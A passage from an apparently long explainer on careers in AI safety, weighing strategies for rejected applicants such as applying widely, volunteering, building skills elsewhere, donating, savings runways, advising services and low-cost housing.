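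Other programmes may have good reason to be wary of trusting near misses. The Lisbon organiser argued that anyone who trusts a programme's graduates should also trust its near misses. But mentors have worked with the graduates for months, while selectors know a near miss only from an application and perhaps a test. Rowe found that most organisations willing to rely on outside screening had already worked with the screeners.

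The number of places also limits what referrals can achieve. A referral can save a narrowly rejected applicant many hours of forms and tests, but if the next programme is full as well, they can only get in by taking someone else's place.

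## Advice and support for applicants

Applicants can't shorten a form or add places to a fellowship, but they can decide what to do after the next rejection. Career advisers and other people in the community suggest six main strategies, some of which contradict each other:

| Strategy | Whom it suits | What it costs if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Apply widely | People early in their careers who don't know which jobs fit them | Many evenings and a long run of rejections |
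| Apply to fewer, better-matched roles | People with a clear specialism | Jobs they wrongly ruled out |
| Stop applying and start a project | People with savings who work well without a boss | Months of living costs, perhaps with no reference at the end |
| Build skills in an ordinary job first | Students, recent graduates and anyone short of money | Little money, but perhaps the years when they could have helped most |
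| Contribute part time or donate | People with dependants, debts or a good salary | Free time, or the money they gave |
| Leave | People who are exhausted or who never get past the first stage | The chance that a later application would have worked |

### How many applications to make

In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, Aird argues that applying for lots of real jobs, grants and degree programmes usually tests people's fit and builds their career capital better than reading, short courses or independent projects do. He recommends doing those other things only if there is time left over.

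In *Junior people should apply to things that they won't get*, Smith (2026) recommends treating each application as an experiment. A work trial shows applicants what the job is like, an interview lets them talk to someone senior, and an employer who rejects them may still refer them for unadvertised jobs. One commenter objected that most organisations give little feedback, often because the applicant was fine and others were better. Smith replied that feedback is much more likely in the final rounds. That matches the 2019 applicant's experience, but it means applicants get feedback only after many hours of work.

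People also disagree about how many applications are normal. The 2025 forum post put the typical number at 100 to 200 or more to reassure people that they can conclude little about themselves from 30 rejections. A commenter called the numbers "crazy" and argued that nobody can make that many good applications, and that most would be for jobs the person had almost no chance of getting. The commenter also suspected that unemployment insurance schemes inflate the figure by requiring people to keep applying.

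According to 80,000 Hours' *How to actually get a job*, it can easily take 20 to 100 leads to find one good job early in a career, and 20 rejections are normal. Leads include friends who might know of an opening and side projects that someone might pay for, so the number of formal applications could be lower.

The higher figure may comfort someone with 20 rejections, but it's a bad target for AI safety applications, which often take many hours each.

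The length of the first stage matters more than the total number of applications. Another commenter gave the example of someone with a 1% chance of an offer worth $20,000 to them, who values their time at $20 an hour. The expected gain from applying is $200. Suppose the first stage takes one hour, the whole process takes 40, and one applicant in ten gets past the first stage. The application then takes 4.9 hours on average, which costs $98, so it is worth making. If the first stage takes ten of the 40 hours, the average cost rises to $260, which is more than the expected gain. It therefore makes sense to apply widely when the first stage is short and to be selective when it is long.

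Even people who favour applying widely set some limits. *When in doubt, apply* addresses people who have already thought about their options, and advises them to skip jobs that don't interest them or that they have less than a 25% chance of accepting. An 80,000 Hours adviser suggests spending about a quarter of application time on dream jobs, half on the most suitable roles, and the rest on safer jobs that build skills outside AI safety. One mid-career professional followed Aird's advice and burned out halfway through. They then volunteered for several organisations and chose their applications more carefully.

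Another 80,000 Hours adviser, in the slides for *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, tells discouraged applicants that most people apply for too few jobs. The adviser also asks them to reopen a failed application, write down the most likely reason for the rejection and find someone who could comment on it. The adviser admits to finding this painful too. But it takes little effort, and it may reveal a mistake that the applicant would otherwise repeat in another 20 applications.

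### Stop applying and start working

*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, from November 2025, gives nearly the opposite advice. Its writer began moving into AI safety full-time that March, spent about seven months focusing on applications, and became discouraged. They concluded that people who keep applying get better at looking competent instead of becoming competent. They recommend a complete change of strategy to people who have short timelines, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves, and have a sufficient financial safety net.

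The writer advises applicants to choose the disaster they would most like to prevent and the one to three interventions most likely to prevent it, then find out who is already working on those interventions. Applicants can then contact those people with a specific offer of free help, or start their own project if nobody is doing the work. The 80,000 Hours slides also recommend specific offers, because "let me know how I can help" leaves a busy person to come up with a task.

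Volunteering or building something useful sometimes leads to a role. A supporter of the post handed the organisation behind the directory AISafety.com to Bryce Robertson, who had been volunteering there. 80,000 Hours hired Luca De Leo after he built a platform that matched people with AI safety jobs, although he still had to go through a multi-stage assessment. The post's writer assumes that a great volunteer is more likely to be hired than someone who applies cold. This is plausible because the employer has seen the volunteer's work, but nobody has counted how many volunteers did good work and weren't hired.

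The Canadian developer is a counterexample. According to *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026), the developer emailed research summaries every couple of weeks to a senior civil servant who was looking for work on AI safety, and later published adapted versions of them. This was a specific offer to someone who wanted the help, but the developer still got no interviews from a year of applications.

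Some readers got stuck on the first step, choosing what to specialise in. The writer took about two months to settle on an international agreement on red lines for AI as a focus. Another commenter spent a long time comparing scenarios before realising that failing to specialise was doing them harm, and suggested that some people should list their top five and roll dice to choose. For a first project, making a reasonable choice now may well be better than waiting months to make the ideal one.

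### Who can afford unpaid work

Many applicants don't meet the four conditions. One commenter thought that anyone with dependants, or without support from their family or country, should concentrate on earning money. Another pointed out that students who drop out may still owe thousands. Several people recommended working on AI safety for a few hours a week alongside a job. One of them had organised mentoring programmes and led an AI Safety Camp project that way.

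The writer replied that filling in applications is unpaid too, so applicants might as well spend that time volunteering. This is a good argument for someone who spends every evening on applications, but it doesn't justify giving up a salary. Much of the disagreement disappears once people separate the decision to stop applying from the decision to quit a job. Someone who swaps applications for a volunteer project loses no income and can go back to applying after a month, while resigning is much harder to undo.

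Unpaid work is also riskier in policy than in software, where a failed tool wastes a few weekends. A clumsy meeting with an official can make the next advocate's job harder. A reader objected that people without contacts and credentials find it hard to just start lobbying, and can do harm if they don't know what they're doing. The writer replied that the work could be as modest as offering to fix mistakes on an organisation's website. The writer had started doing a form of policy advocacy this way, and tried to limit the danger by learning from others and getting feedback quickly. Beginners in policy would be wise to start by helping someone experienced.

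Marais managed to combine volunteering with paid work. Two advice services, Probably Good and AI Safety Quest, had encouraged her to prioritise her voluntary projects and take a course. She doubts the common advice to write publicly about AI safety, because it seems a poor use of time for an operations specialist. But when 80,000 Hours surveyed almost 40 AI safety organisations, employers consistently recommended making work public, including useful tools and finished projects as well as essays. A designer could follow this advice by publishing a redesigned website.

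### Building skills in an ordinary job

The 2025 post about rejection also recommends spending up to five years gaining experience elsewhere. It describes two people who did this. One spent three or four years in public- and private-sector jobs while volunteering and writing a blog, and now leads communications at the School for Moral Ambition. The other retrained in data science, worked as a consultant for three years and became research director of an animal advocacy think tank. The author picked both stories because they ended well, and neither is about AI safety.

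A commenter with more than nine years of work experience raised a better objection, that many experienced applicants lack contacts in the movement more than they lack skills. Another five years in an ordinary job may not help them much unless they also get to know people in the field.

Five years seems long to people who expect transformative AI soon. The post's author argued that it might well not arrive by 2030, so preparing for later years was still a good bet. Todd's suggestion of spending one or two years learning a useful skill would be quicker, and he told 80,000 Hours that people could do this at a start-up, in government or in another cause. The slides suggest considering skills that someone could learn to a decent level in 6 to 12 months of focused work.

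This strategy is the safest for most people without savings. If they never get into AI safety, they still have a salary, recent experience and probably a better CV.

### Donating or leaving

People who already earn a good salary can contribute without changing jobs. MacKinlay concludes that someone like Alice should usually keep donating unless she has strong evidence that she would be exceptional in the field. She could even donate the $25,000 that a six-month search would cost her. Todd thinks a career change does more good when people can manage it, but he also sees plenty of uses for money. He said METR, which measures AI systems' capabilities, told him it had about 30 amazing projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter.

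Some commenters on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommended saving money to fund your own work later. One called this the most cost-effective donation most capable people could find, because money loses value as it passes through several organisations. Another would rather fund someone else now, because work done today matters more than work done in several years, and a grantmaker has already vetted the other person. The second view seems stronger for anyone who believes timelines are short. Still, people who save can use the money to pay rent if their plans change.

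Almost no advisers tell people to leave. The 2025 post calls 30 rejections a poor reason to give up on doing good through a career. The developer declined to advise either way and told readers to look for a good survey of people who had attempted the switch, but no such survey seems to exist. Leaving doesn't have to be permanent, and people who have run out of energy or money can stop without first proving that their chances were hopeless.

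### Testing fit before resigning

Applicants can learn a lot before they give up any income. The 80,000 Hours adviser who proposed dividing up application time recommends a couple of dozen hours of reading, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. Applicants can then try small projects over a weekend or a few evenings, such as a free technical course or a blog post about a think tank's report. These projects show whether they enjoy the work and improve at it. They also need to apply to find out whether anyone would hire them, and MacKinlay advises trying a few roles before leaving a job.

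MacKinlay also recommends applying for a career transition grant, which pays someone's living costs while they retrain or look for work. A grant slows the rate at which applicants spend their savings and is a sign that an informed funder believes in them. He says that people who can't get one from a major funder shouldn't quit their jobs.

An applicant learns more from a grant than from a refusal. Suppose strong candidates have a 30% chance of getting a grant and weak candidates have a 5% chance. An applicant who sees a 50% chance that they are strong, and otherwise weak, should raise that to about 86% after a grant, but lower it only to 42% after a refusal. MacKinlay's rule still makes sense for most people, mainly because a refused applicant would have to pay for the search themselves.

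### How much to save and when to stop

80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* (2015) bases its range on how quickly someone could find work again, whether anyone depends on them and how much their income varies. A young freelancer with a waiting list of clients might need only a couple of months' savings. People who want the option of taking six months to change careers need another six months' savings, unless someone else would support them.

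A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* proposed a stricter rule, that people leaving a job to work on AI safety should have at least six months more runway than they plan to use, and preferably a year more. Someone with ten months of runway could then search for at most four months. If they resigned at the start of July, they could wait until the end of October, just long enough to hear back from GovAI. If they wanted to keep a full year in reserve, they couldn't afford to resign yet.

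*Having a savings target seems important. (Not financial advice.)* argues that six months' savings may not be enough if AI makes office jobs scarce. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years has particular reason to worry about finding their old kind of job again. This counts against the idea that short timelines make savings worthless. It's also a reason to choose the larger reserve, although requiring 18 months' savings for a six-month search will exclude most people.

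A stopping date protects applicants' savings only if they set it before they start applying and begin looking for other work when it arrives. *How to actually get a job* puts the average spell of US unemployment at six months, so starting to look with one month of savings left is too late. 80,000 Hours' *Planning to adapt* recommends regular reviews and a backup plan, and warns that people find it harder to change direction once they have invested a lot.

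Applicants also need a rule based on results. The mid-career professional who burned out suggested changing direction or giving up after about 100 hours without any signal or progress, and adjusting that limit for a person's finances, free time and motivation. By this rule, the Canadian developer would probably have stopped well before a year, while Chapman could have continued because he was reaching work tests. The break-even formula is more precise, but few applicants know their odds well enough to use it.

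A sensible plan could combine the two rules. For example, an applicant could decide to start looking for ordinary work on 1 November, or after 100 hours if nobody has offered an interview or work test by then. They could agree on this plan with a friend, who may find it easier to be objective after a promising rejection.

### Career advisers

Several services offer free advice. The application form in 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* takes about ten minutes, and applicants usually hear back within two weeks. 80,000 Hours can't speak with everyone who applies. An automated system helps with the first review and may decide without a person checking the result, but applicants can ask for another review or apply again later.

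Huon Porteous, who runs the organisation's career services, has said that applicants who aren't mainly interested in AI face a higher bar. His own application for advising was once rejected, and some rejections made him lose all momentum in his job searches. A service meant to help people with rejection can therefore reject them too, though the form takes only ten minutes, which limits the wasted effort.

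80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their plans to something with more impact. These are the provider's own figures, and they cover only people who got an advising call. They also don't show how many of those people found jobs. It would be more useful to applicants to know how many advised people found suitable work within a year, compared with similar people who didn't get a call.

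Since September 2026, people have also been able to use an AI adviser without applying. *AI Uplift for Careers* (Addison, Luca et al., 2026) describes testing it on users who correctly suspect that a job is too much of a stretch, to make sure it doesn't give them empty encouragement. This test is useful because human insiders have often encouraged applicants who then were unsuccessful.

The provider reports an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 for its AI adviser, from 911 responses. The adviser asks for the rating after its fourth message, so the score mostly reflects first impressions. Addison has seen it give poorly calibrated answers and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. Applicants could start by asking it for reasons not to apply for a particular job.

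### Therapy groups and cheap housing

Rethink Wellbeing runs free, peer-led groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It planned a new round for November 2026, with people in AI safety among its main priorities. Its operations lead says earlier rounds suggest that the programme can add four to eight productive hours a week. That estimate is based on a general effective altruism audience and doesn't show whether the groups relieve distress after rejection, although the methods could plausibly help with guilt and self-doubt.

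Rethink Wellbeing has trouble reaching people outside its usual forums, chat groups and contacts at organisations. It has considered offering the programme through employers as a staff benefit. This could reach more workers, but rejected applicants have no such employer and would still need a way to sign up on their own.

People who want individual help can search the EA Mental Health Navigator, which lists about 80 therapists and coaches, or a list compiled by readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. One coach received only about a dozen enquiries from the EA community outside conferences in nearly five years, and concluded that enough help was available but people weren't seeking it. Cost could be one reason, since someone living on savings may not be able to afford a private therapist. An EA Forum writer who had used such lists to look for a therapist didn't find them very helpful.

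The EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, offers free or low-cost food and accommodation to people working on projects to improve the world. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written by someone the hotel supported, recommends it as a way to make savings last longer and meet people in AI safety. A commenter found it ironic that a piece telling people to apply less recommends somewhere else to apply. The piece also warned in November 2025 that the hotel would run out of money within a few months without new donations, so it would be risky to resign from a job on the assumption that a room will be available.

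Cheap housing in another country doesn't help everyone. Parents may be unable to move, people with loans still have to repay them, and visa rules can restrict unpaid work as well as paid work. An 80,000 Hours adviser has acknowledged that most EA jobs are in the UK or the US, and that citizens of those countries have a significant advantage. Applicants should check whether they can legally take a job before spending weeks on the application, because neither better preparation nor more savings will make them eligible.
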